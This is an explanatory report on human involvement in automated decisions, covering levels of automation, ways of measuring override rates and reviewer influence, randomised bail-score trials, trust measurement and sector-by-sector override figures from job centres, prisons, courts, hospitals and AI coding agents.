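# Human involvement in automated decisions: how often people override machines, and what that does to confidence

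## What can a person do in an automated decision?

In automated decision-making, software makes a decision about a person or case, or proposes one that a person may accept or change. Banks use it for credit, welfare agencies for benefits, employers for job applications and hospitals for diagnosis. The software need not be artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system built on fixed rules can automate a decision just as a trained model can.

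Most automated decision systems keep a role for people, and many laws require one. Researchers have asked how much those people change the outcomes, and whether their presence is a good reason for confidence. The answers depend heavily on where in the process the person is involved. "A human is involved" can describe a clerk who reads every file or a manager who approved a cut-off score a year ago and has not looked since.

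Take one loan application. An applicant asks a bank for €15,000. Software collects the applicant's account history and debt record and computes a score from 0 to 100 for how likely repayment is. The bank approves scores of 70 and above and refuses scores below 40. This applicant gets 38. (The bank and its figures are fictional.)

### Where a person can act

Before the application arrived, people had already chosen which data the software would use, which past loans to train it on and where to set the cut-offs. With a cut-off of 35, the bank would not have refused this applicant outright. The people who set the rules probably have the most power, since their choices affect every application, but they never see the applicant.

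A loan officer may also have to approve each case before a letter goes out. The officer is then the reviewer, the person who sees the system's output and can accept or change it. The value of this review depends on what the officer knows. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper about supervising AI agents that write code, observes that a person who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a rule that asks only for approval or rejection. Lumbroso does not object to quick approvals in themselves, because a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. An officer who sees only "38, refuse" knows less than one who also sees that a disputed phone bill lowered the score. For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends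 that more than one person check the case independently, with a set procedure for settling disagreements.

Reading every file is expensive, so the bank may send the officer only the scores between 40 and 70. The officer never sees an applicant who scores 38. This makes the trigger for passing on a case important, but the EDPS warns against assuming that a good one exists. A system can register high uncertainty and still continue because nobody built in a way to hand the case to a person. The EDPS gives an example of a sensible trigger from welfare, where a file should go to a person if an income record contradicts the income the claimant declared. The same check would suit a bank, but it would miss an error that doesn't contradict anything else in the applicant's file.

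In another arrangement, the software makes the decisions and an operator monitors it. If refusals jump from 20 percent to 60 percent one morning because a data feed has broken, the operator can step in. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, meaning the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, as well as the power to change single decisions. Monitoring works well for faults that affect many decisions at once, but much less well for one mistaken refusal among thousands of sound ones. Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control. She argued that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the same operator to make sure it is working. The operator cannot check each step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable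 overall.

Finally, the applicant can appeal. An appeal is a request by the decision subject, the person the decision is about, to have a decision reviewed after it is made. An override is a reviewer's replacement of the system's output with a different decision. A successful appeal against a software decision often ends in an override, but most overrides need no appeal. An officer may change a proposed refusal to an approval before the applicant has heard anything, and the applicant may never learn of the proposed refusal. An appeal may also challenge a decision that a person made, and it may leave the decision unchanged. Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a right to ask for human review afterwards leaves it to the individual to act once the harm is done, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to do so.

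### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases from engineering are usually used to describe these arrangements. A system has a human in the loop if no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The officer who approves every loan is in the loop, and the operator watching the refusal rate is on it. The referral arrangement has a human in the loop only for scores from 40 to 70, so a bank that calls its lending "human in the loop" because of those referrals is describing only part of its business. People who set rules beforehand or hear appeals afterwards are outside the loop.

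The European Commission's expert group on AI used the terms less strictly in 2019. It defined human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. This definition requires only that a person can intervene. A bank whose officers could open any file but opened none would arguably meet it, but would plainly fail the stricter one. The group also included involvement in the system's design under human on the loop, and added a third term, human in command, for oversight of the whole system, including the choice of whether to use it.

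### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators on the surface shared the work of searching and handling objects with a computer. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The version in common use has ten levels, which apply to the loan as follows.

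| Level | Division of work | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software gives no help | The officer reads the papers and decides |
| 2 | The software lists all the options | The screen shows approve, refuse, lend less, ask for a guarantor |
| 3 | The software narrows the options to a few | The screen shows refuse or lend less |
| 4 | The software suggests one option | The screen shows refuse; the officer decides and writes the letter |
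| 5 | The software carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The officer clicks, and the refusal goes out |
| 6 | The software allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | The software acts, then always informs a person | The refusal goes out and the officer gets a notice |
| 8 | The software acts and informs a person only on request | The officer can look the refusal up |
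| 9 | The software acts and itself determines whether to inform a person | The officer hears only of refusals that the software flags |
| 10 | The software decides and acts without any person | No one at the bank hears of it |

This wording comes from a later adaptation. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), even the lowest level in the original had a computer carrying out what the person had decided.

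The border between levels 5 and 6 matters most for this report. An officer who does nothing blocks the decision at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. The human has therefore moved from in the loop to on the loop, although the screen might look almost identical and the officer's formal powers have barely changed.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the scale's levels more seriously than expected. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says the original report was not meant to give any. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who quotes Sheridan's remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects that a single line from full human control to full automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high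 degree of both. In one such design, which doesn't fit naturally into any of the ten levels, a lender's software would assemble and score the whole file, and the officer could correct any entry, watch the score change and refuse to follow it.

### Four stages within one decision

A single number also can't show that parts of a decision may be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allowed each stage its own level of automation. Their aim was more practical than that of the 1978 report. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so they wanted a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far.

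Two fictional lenders show what the division brings out.

| Stage | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software fetches the account and debt records (high) | A clerk types in figures from paper payslips (low) |
| Analysing it | Software computes the score (high) | Software computes the score (high) |
| Deciding | Software suggests a decision; an officer makes it (level 4) | Software applies the cut-off; no person reviews the result (level 10) |
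| Acting | Software sends the letter once the officer approves (level 5) | A clerk telephones the applicant with the result (low) |

The second bank employs people at two of the four stages, and the applicant speaks to one of them. Neither can change the outcome, whereas a single officer at the first bank can. The number of people who handle a file is therefore a poor measure of the human share of the decision, meaning how much of it people determine. Anyone measuring that share carefully has to specify which stage they mean.

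Real systems are uneven in this way too. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software for analysing data through charts, and found only five of the levels in use. Dupo, a tool that helps designers adapt charts to different screens, worked at more than one level. One part offered a selection of designs, while a simpler part recommended a single next step.

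Even with the stages separated, how automated a suggestion is remains debatable. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reproduces a classification that puts level 4, a single suggestion, under "no autonomy / manual". The EDPS leans the other way, noting that the software has already selected data and drawn inferences from them by the time a suggestion reaches the screen. Where people rely heavily on such suggestions, it says, an organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The classification describes who has authority over the decision, while the EDPS is concerned with influence. At the first bank the officer has all of the authority, but finding out how much influence the officer has requires evidence of how decisions are made in practice.

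### Whose confidence is at stake

The people whose confidence is at stake in a decision process want different things from it. The applicant, as the decision subject, wants the right answer in their own case and a chance to correct mistakes. The officer wants to clear a queue and protect their reputation. Following the software is often safer for the reviewer, regardless of how it affects the applicant. The EDPS notes that reviewers may leave an output unchanged because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves correct.

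Managers are responsible for speed, cost and consistency, and they can see overrides as a problem. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Some local managers discouraged staff from changing the category, or forbade it, because they feared scrutiny from above. Reviewers also adopt their employer's priorities without being told to. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported by the EDPS, 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. Applicants may therefore be wrong to assume that the officer reviewing their case is on their side.

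The wider public includes people who will never apply for this loan but live under the same systems, whether as taxpayers, voters or possible future applicants. Green explains that people have conflicting expectations of government officials, wanting them to treat everyone alike but also to respond to individual circumstances. Regulators look for records of overrides, audits and evidence that a reviewer could have acted. Green worries that a human reviewer can satisfy lawmakers too easily, giving them a false sense of security while agencies and software vendors shift the blame for errors onto junior staff. If so, human review could make regulators more confident in a system even when the reviewer has good reason to lose confidence in it.

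### What "confidence" covers

"Confidence" here covers several attitudes and the behaviour that may follow from them. It never means the "confidence score" that some systems display, which is a statistical estimate of how certain a prediction is.

Trust is the expectation that a process will work competently and in good faith when one cannot check it. Perceived fairness is a judgement about how someone was treated. Procedural fairness is the part of that judgement that concerns how the bank reached its decision, rather than what it decided. Acceptance is the willingness to live with a decision or to use a system. Reliance is the officer's conduct, specifically whether their decision follows the score.

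People's attitudes toward an automated decision often don't match what they do about it. An applicant may think the procedure unfair but accept the refusal because appealing takes too much effort. An officer may distrust the score but follow it because each override requires a written justification. Another officer may say in a survey that the software is excellent and then ignore it. A questionnaire can measure attitudes, but researchers have to observe what people do to measure reliance. Whether the decision was good is a separate question, since people can trust a bad process and resent an accurate one.

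People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. It includes acting on bad advice, as when a loan officer refuses a loan although the payslips in the file show that the software has the wrong income. It also includes failing to act because no alert appeared, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip that the software did not flag.

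Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. A loan officer shows it by relying on personal impressions instead of a score that predicts repayment better.

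## How do studies measure the human share of a decision?

The same records can support different statements about how much people decide. Suppose the bank in the loan example receives 1,000 applications in a month. Software decides 800 of them alone and passes 200 to a loan officer, each with a proposed decision. The officer changes 10 of those proposed decisions. The bank could truthfully advertise that people take part in 20 percent of its decisions (200 of 1,000). An auditor could report an override rate of 5 percent (10 of the 200 reviewed). A consumer group could complain that people change 1 percent of outcomes (10 of 1,000).

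The share of outcomes changed equals the share of cases reviewed multiplied by the override rate: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Another bank could reach the same 1 percent by reviewing every application and overriding one in a hundred, and a third could reach it by reviewing only 20 applications and overriding half of them. An applicant would have good reason to care about the difference, so a single percentage means little without its denominator.

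Researchers also use measures that aren't based on counting cases. The table shows the main ones for the bank. The figures for time and for the experiment described below are invented.

| Measure | The bank's figure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Level assigned by design | Level 10 for 800 applications, level 5 for 200 | Who has formal authority |
| Percentage stated to survey respondents | Whatever the researcher writes, such as 25% | How people react to a description |
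| Share of cases reviewed | 20% | How often a person acts on a case |
| Override rate | 5% | How often reviewers depart from the output |
| Share of outcomes changed | 1% | How far results differ from those of the software alone |
| Time spent per case | 3 minutes per reviewed application | The most attention a case could have received |
| Causal effect of showing the output | 10 percentage points more agreement | How far the software moves the reviewer |

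### What the simple measures leave out

Researchers can establish the level assigned by design from a manual or a flow chart before a system has handled any cases. The level stays the same even if officers stop reading the files. The bank's mean level would be 9, but this average is not meaningful because the ten levels only rank arrangements, and the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 9 to 10.

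Survey researchers sometimes state the human share as a percentage, for instance when asking how much human involvement people want. A respondent might read that "a person contributes 25 percent of the decision and an AI system 75 percent". The percentage is easy to vary in an experiment, but it has no fixed meaning. One respondent may imagine that a person decides every fourth case, and another that a person has a quarter of the say in every case. The answers show how people react to the number, which may not correspond to any arrangement that an organization could set up.

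The share of cases reviewed has a clearer meaning, but it counts a careful reading and a reflexive click equally. Its interpretation also depends on which cases reach the officer. The 200 referrals could be the most doubtful applications, where judgement matters most, or a random sample for quality control.

A low override rate is especially hard to interpret. The software may be right nearly every time, or the loan officer may be too busy or too timid to object. A high rate could come from poor software or from an officer who dislikes algorithms. The rate also depends on what the bank logs. An officer who corrects a wrong income figure and runs the score again may turn a refusal into an approval without any override appearing in the records. The bank must decide, too, whether cutting a €15,000 loan to €14,500 counts as an override.

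Overrides changed 1 percent of outcomes, but people may also have influenced the other 99 percent. They set the cut-offs, and changing these would not count as an override, however many applicants it affected. The officer might also have made the same decision without the software in most of the 190 cases where they accepted its proposal.

Time per case sets an upper limit on attention. Spending three minutes on each of 200 applications a month takes ten hours, which averages 36 seconds for each of the 1,000 applicants. Averages can hide large differences between cases, since an officer who spends one minute on each of 190 files and 41 minutes on each of the other ten also averages three minutes. A file may also be open without anyone reading it, and an experienced officer may need less time than a novice to spot the same error. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because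 nobody can check ten pages of bank statements in four seconds.

### Weight of advice

Laboratory researchers can measure influence within a single decision by asking for an answer twice, once before the advice and once after it. If the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 40 percent, sees the software's estimate of 60 percent, and settles on 55 percent. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, so the officer moved three quarters of the way to the software's figure. The officer's first estimate keeps the remaining weight of 0.25, since 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

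The formula gives no result when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, so cases of full agreement drop out. When the two are close, small changes in the estimate can produce very large weights. For example, an officer who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 3. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and researchers have to choose whether to keep such values. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may describe a group that compromises or one in which half the people copy the software and the other half ignore it.

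Many decisions have no numerical answer, so researchers count how often people switch answers after seeing a machine's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This kind of figure can understate the algorithm's influence, because people have no reason to switch when the advice matches their first answer. It is more useful to divide the number of switches by the number of cases in which the advice and the first answer differed.

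Both measures need the person's answer from before they saw the machine's recommendation, which is rarely recorded outside the laboratory. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed the methods of 83 papers and found 14 studies that asked for a decision, showed a recommendation and asked again. In 46 others, participants saw the recommendation straight away. This design is closer to normal work, but researchers can't tell whether a participant followed the advice or already agreed with it.

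### Hiding the output from the reviewer

An experiment can solve this problem without asking anyone to answer twice. The bank could hide the software's proposal from the officer in a randomly chosen half of the referred applications, while still recording it. Suppose officers match the software in 95 percent of files when they see its proposal and in 85 percent when they don't. Seeing the proposal then raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and most of the matches would have happened without it.

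The model for this kind of measurement is an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, present it as the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in criminal justice. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or to require a deposit of cash bail first. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses criminal history and age to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

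Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers, so the split was effectively random. In both groups the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job or family.

The first analysis counted only the first arrest in the study for each of 1,891 people. It found that the score had little overall effect on decisions, with the judge granting 705 signature bonds in each group. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later compared each decision with the recommendation in the same case and found patterns that the totals had hidden.

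| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds overall | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

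The score made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and the two effects cancelled out in the total. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is plausibly between about 2 and 10 points. This is also a net figure, so any cases where the score led the judge to do the opposite of what it recommended would offset some of the movement towards it.

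The experiment also shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received the score's recommendations "followed" them 70 percent of the time. That word implies the recommendations had an effect, but the Dane County judge agreed with 69.9 percent of recommendations without seeing them.

The human share can be measured by comparing a person's decisions with what the machine alone would have decided, or with what the person would have decided without it. The judge who saw the score departed from it in 24.5 percent of cases, and seeing it changed a net 5.6 percent of decisions. Both figures suggest that the judge remained the dominant influence. A bank officer who accepts 95 percent of a program's proposals might look far more dependent on software, but confirming that would require comparison cases in which the proposal was hidden.

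Random assignment also helps to show whether the score made decisions more accurate. A judge's decision affects what researchers can observe. They can count a mistake when someone on a signature bond commits a new crime, but when someone on cash bail doesn't, they can't tell whether the bail was unnecessary. Because chance created the two groups, however, each should contain about the same proportion of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If the judge with the score grants signature bonds to more of these people, that judge must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference, although the score did affect some decisions.

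These analyses used interim data. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. But these shifts did not clearly change what happened afterwards. Across all cases, 28 percent with the score and 27 percent without it led to a new offence, a difference that chance could easily explain. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score did not separate high from low risk well and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently because of bail.

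A related trial in Utah suggests that judges can override a score often and still be influenced by it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in which judges worked from paper files without a hearing. The judges were much stricter than the score. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of cases when they could not see the score and in 46.1 percent when they could. Counting the smaller number of disagreements in the other direction, judges who saw the score departed from it in about half of all cases. Yet seeing the score raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, almost the same as in Dane County, where overrides were half as common. In Utah the total number of cash bail decisions changed as well, because most of the disagreement ran in one direction.

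Hiding a score tests the effect of having one at all. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment in selective college admissions that instead varied which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw for the same application. Seeing any score might make reviewers read a file more carefully, but that influence is present in both conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the score's value. The design also avoids the disadvantage some applicants could face if reviewers were denied information they would normally have.

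### Reviewers may change during the experiment

All these experiments treat each case as separate. The Dane County analysis assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another, an assumption statisticians call "no interference". This is reasonable for many drug trials, where one patient's pill does not affect another patient. But in Dane County the same judge saw the score in some cases and not in others, so seeing it could have affected decisions in the cases without it.

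Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this breaks the assumption. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability of following a recommendation that the judge would otherwise have gone against. Earlier studies usually treated responsiveness as a fixed trait, but Raji and Liu let it depend on what the judge has already seen and work out the consequences under three models of behaviour.

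In their exposure model, judges who see the score more often become more responsive to it. People like to handle cases consistently, so a judge who has the score only half the time may learn to work without it. In its simplest form, the model is:

**responsiveness = b + a × (share of past cases in which the judge saw the score)**

Suppose the judge's starting responsiveness, b, is 0.2, the strength of the exposure effect, a, is 0.4, and always following the recommendations would add cash bail in a net 10 of every 100 cases. A judge who sees the score half the time has a responsiveness of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the experiment measures an effect of 4 percentage points. If the court then shows the score in every case, responsiveness rises to 0.6 and the effect to 6 points. The experiment therefore underestimates the effect of adopting the score by a third.

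In the capacity model, judges can respond to only so many warnings and become less responsive as high-risk predictions accumulate. A trial that shows them half the scores also shows them half the warnings, so it makes the opposite error and overestimates the effect of full adoption. In the low-trust model, judges become less responsive as they see the score make mistakes. That requires feedback they often lack, because they may not learn what happened to one defendant before deciding about the next.

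Imai and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They analysed only first arrests and tested whether the order of cases with and without the score made a difference, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test cannot detect the problem they describe, because it shuffles the order of the cases but leaves the proportion with a score at one half. After enough cases, they argue, the judge settles into habits suited to that proportion, and these affect every later decision in much the same way, whatever the order.

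Raji and Liu recommend randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score, some never do and others see it part of the time. But if one judge always sees the score and another never does, any difference between their decisions might come from their personalities. Raji and Liu avoid this problem in their calculations by assuming identical judges, but a real trial would need many judges for the differences to average out, and they say the Dane County experiment had only one.

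The size of the problem in practice is unknown. Raji and Liu reran the Dane County data with simulated judges and found that changing who saw the score could alter the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results depend on how Raji and Liu chose to make the simulated judges behave. There is some evidence that real judges change too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes Stevenson and Doleac's research on sentencing in Virginia, where judges used risk scores less over time.

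Despite the criticism, the 5.6-point effect is still a fair estimate for a judge who sees the score in half of all cases, but it is risky to apply it to a court that uses the score all the time. Dane County has since become such a court, with the score available in all assessed cases since January 2020, according to a presentation by the research organisation MDRC (2023). Comparing decisions before and after that date would not easily show whether the estimate still holds, because the pandemic shutdown began two months later.

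### Measuring confidence

Researchers who study confidence face a different difficulty, because attitudes leave no direct record. The simplest method is to ask one question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", with answers from 0 to 100. This takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it throughout an experiment. In a study by Yang, Schemanske and Searle (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with help from an imperfect automated aid, and rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 attempts. Trust fell more after the aid made a mistake than it rose after a correct answer, and it fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong. Most studies ask only at the end, so they can't distinguish someone whose trust is growing from someone whose trust is collapsing if both give the same rating at that moment.

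A single question also leaves the meaning of "trust" to the respondent. Researchers define it inconsistently too. Only 22 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed defined trust at all, and they used 11 different definitions. The most common, in ten papers, describes trust as an attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Vereschak and colleagues draw on this definition and on research on trust between people to set three requirements for trust. The person must have something to lose, the person must expect a good result, and trust must be an attitude rather than just a behaviour. Only three of the 11 definitions mentioned vulnerability.

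A participant who accepts advice about a fictional loan loses nothing if it is wrong. Vereschak and colleagues would call that participant's attitude confidence rather than trust, because trust involves vulnerability. It may not predict how the same person would feel about advice on their own mortgage. The samples are also narrow. In more than nine out of ten experiments, the participants used the system themselves, and very few studies asked people affected by someone else's use of it, such as applicants or patients. Findings about reviewers' trust therefore can't substitute for findings about the trust of people subject to the decisions.

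Public opinion research has similar problems. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use "perception", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Nearly 60 percent of the studies relied on surveys, and about 12 percent used survey experiments, which randomly vary what respondents read. An ordinary survey can show that people say they prefer human review, but to find out whether it makes them more confident, researchers need to vary whether human review is present and compare the answers.

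Justice scales use several questions to measure fairness. They come largely from research on how employees judge their employers' decisions, and usually cover the fairness of the outcome, the procedure, the explanation and the personal treatment separately. To measure procedural fairness, a researcher might ask whether a bank applied its rules consistently, used accurate information and gave the applicant a chance to respond. Averaging several answers makes the result less dependent on the wording of one question. But some scales ask whether people could appeal. If an experiment lets people appeal to a human and then uses such a scale, part of any increase in the score only shows that respondents noticed the appeal.

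The outcome of a decision can also affect how people rate the procedure. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that compared five styles of explanation for algorithmic decisions. Fairness ratings depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the style of explanation. A bank whose human reviewers approve more loans might therefore get better fairness ratings without having a fairer procedure. To avoid this, researchers need to compare people who received the same outcome.

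The ability-benevolence-integrity scale measures perceived trustworthiness. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is concern for the other person's interests, and integrity is keeping to principles that the other person accepts. The distinctions are useful for human review, because a loan applicant may think that software predicts repayment better but that a loan officer cares more about the applicant. Vereschak and colleagues warn against treating perceived trustworthiness as trust. A patient can believe that a doctor is competent and honest and still refuse a dangerous operation.

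Benevolence is also awkward to ask about when the subject is software, and respondents may answer with the bank or its staff in mind. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven decision subjects, and found that trust in the systems depended more on the other people involved than on the systems' features. A questionnaire about human review should therefore ask separately about the software, the reviewer and the organisation.

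Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as whether people follow an algorithm's advice, ask for it, check it or delegate the decision to the algorithm. Delegation is a demanding test of trust if participants earn money for correct answers, because handing over the decision then puts their own pay at risk. But people may also delegate because they find the task tedious, doubt their own ability or want something else to blame. An applicant may choose an automatic decision today over an officer's decision in two weeks because they need the money sooner.

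Vereschak and colleagues therefore recommend the term "trust-related behavioral measure" for such observations. Their example is a patient who follows a doctor's advice because there is no alternative, or who trusts the advice but doesn't follow it because they can't afford the treatment. People subject to a decision often have no alternative either. Most loan applicants, for example, cannot choose who or what assesses them, so completing an application is weak evidence of their confidence in the process.

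## How much do people intervene in practice, sector by sector?

Few organisations publish how often their staff overrule software. The available figures come from scattered sources, such as an official's remark to a journalist, a company's usage logs or an insurer's internal documents. The table lists the best-documented ones. Those from before 2025 are historical, and some describe systems that are no longer in use.

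| Sector | System | What the figure counts | Out of what total | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job centres | Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Profiles that clerks changed | Profiles calculated | Just under 1% | Early years of a 2014–2019 system |
| Prisons | RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk ratings that professionals changed | Ratings given | 1%, or up to 5%, according to the same official | 2021 |
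| Policing | VioGén, Spain | Risk scores that police accepted | Scores given | About 95% | 2024 |
| Criminal courts | Public Safety Assessment, Dane County | Bail decisions that departed from the recommendation | 948 cases in which the judge saw the score | 24.5% | Published 2024 |
| Hospitals | Drug safety alerts | Alerts that clinicians dismissed | Alerts shown | 49% to 96%, depending on the study | Published 2006 |
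| Health insurance | Cigna's claim review, United States | Average time a doctor spent on a refusal | More than 300,000 refusals | 1.2 seconds | Two months of 2022 |
| Government | Systems reported by New South Wales state bodies | Tools that structure an official's decision | 136 systems | 45 (33%) | 2023 |
| Software development | Claude Code | Permission requests that users rejected | Permission requests | 3% | 2026 |
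| Software development | Claude Code | Plans that users rejected | Plans presented for approval | 39% | 2026 |
| Software development | Claude Code | Turns that users interrupted | Turns of work by the agent | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Mixed, about half software | Agents using Anthropic's models | Actions with some apparent human involvement | Sample of 998,481 actions | 73% | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
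| Online moderation | EU Transparency Database | Decisions taken without a person | Published decisions | No comparable figure, because platforms classify differently | Since 2023 |
| Consumer credit | Credit scores | Decisions that went against the score | Scored applications | Lenders rarely publish it | – |

### Job centres, prisons and police

Poland's job centres have the lowest override rate in the table, although many of them had a low opinion of the software. It placed each unemployed person in one of three profiles, using 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, including age, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview in which staff had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as the 22 permitted answers to a question about the main obstacle to finding work. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About 30 percent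 of people were placed in the third profile, for which local centres had little to offer.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks changed the profiling result in just under 1 case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider cases closely, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Many job centres were dissatisfied with the system even though clerks rarely overrode it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent concluded that the system should change.

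The figure may also miss some of the influence people had. AlgorithmWatch reports that some offices adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. Some applicants also learned to steer the result after the campaign group Panoptykon obtained and published the questions and scoring rules. A clerk could affect the profile by picking a different answer from the list of 22 before the software generated it, and this would not count as an override. After a Constitutional Court ruling, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, so there will be no newer figure.

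Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves, attack others in prison or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff first answer ten questions. If the result is high, they complete a 43-question version, which includes an interview. About a hundred staff act as validators, who check whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered.

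Two override figures have been published, both from Jordi Camps, a senior official in charge of rehabilitation. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes him as saying that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021), in the El País article *RisCanvi*, cites him as saying that professionals change the rating in only 1 percent of cases. The two statements are compatible, since "if not more" allows for 99 percent, but neither comes with case counts.

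*Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of the prison algorithm, covered 174,874 screening and full assessments from 2010 to 2021. Staff would have changed about 1,750 of them at a constant rate of 1 percent, or about 8,700 at 5 percent. The audit also contains a table of "discrepancies" of up to a few percent between the ratings on file and those from the auditors' reconstruction of the algorithm. The table measures how accurate the reconstruction was, not how often staff overrode the algorithm.

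A validator who accepts a risk rating is not yet deciding whether to release the prisoner. Marian Martínez, a psychologist in the prison service, told Pascual that a prisoner rated high-risk may still be allowed out, with a shorter leave or an electronic tag. The judge then makes the final decision on matters such as parole. Camps's figures therefore measure agreement with the risk rating, not how often release decisions go against it.

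They also leave out people without a valid risk assessment. In February 2025 the newspaper Ara reported on a study of violent incidents in Catalan prisons. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved, 5,785 (almost four in five) had no valid assessment, so staff had no current rating to accept or change.

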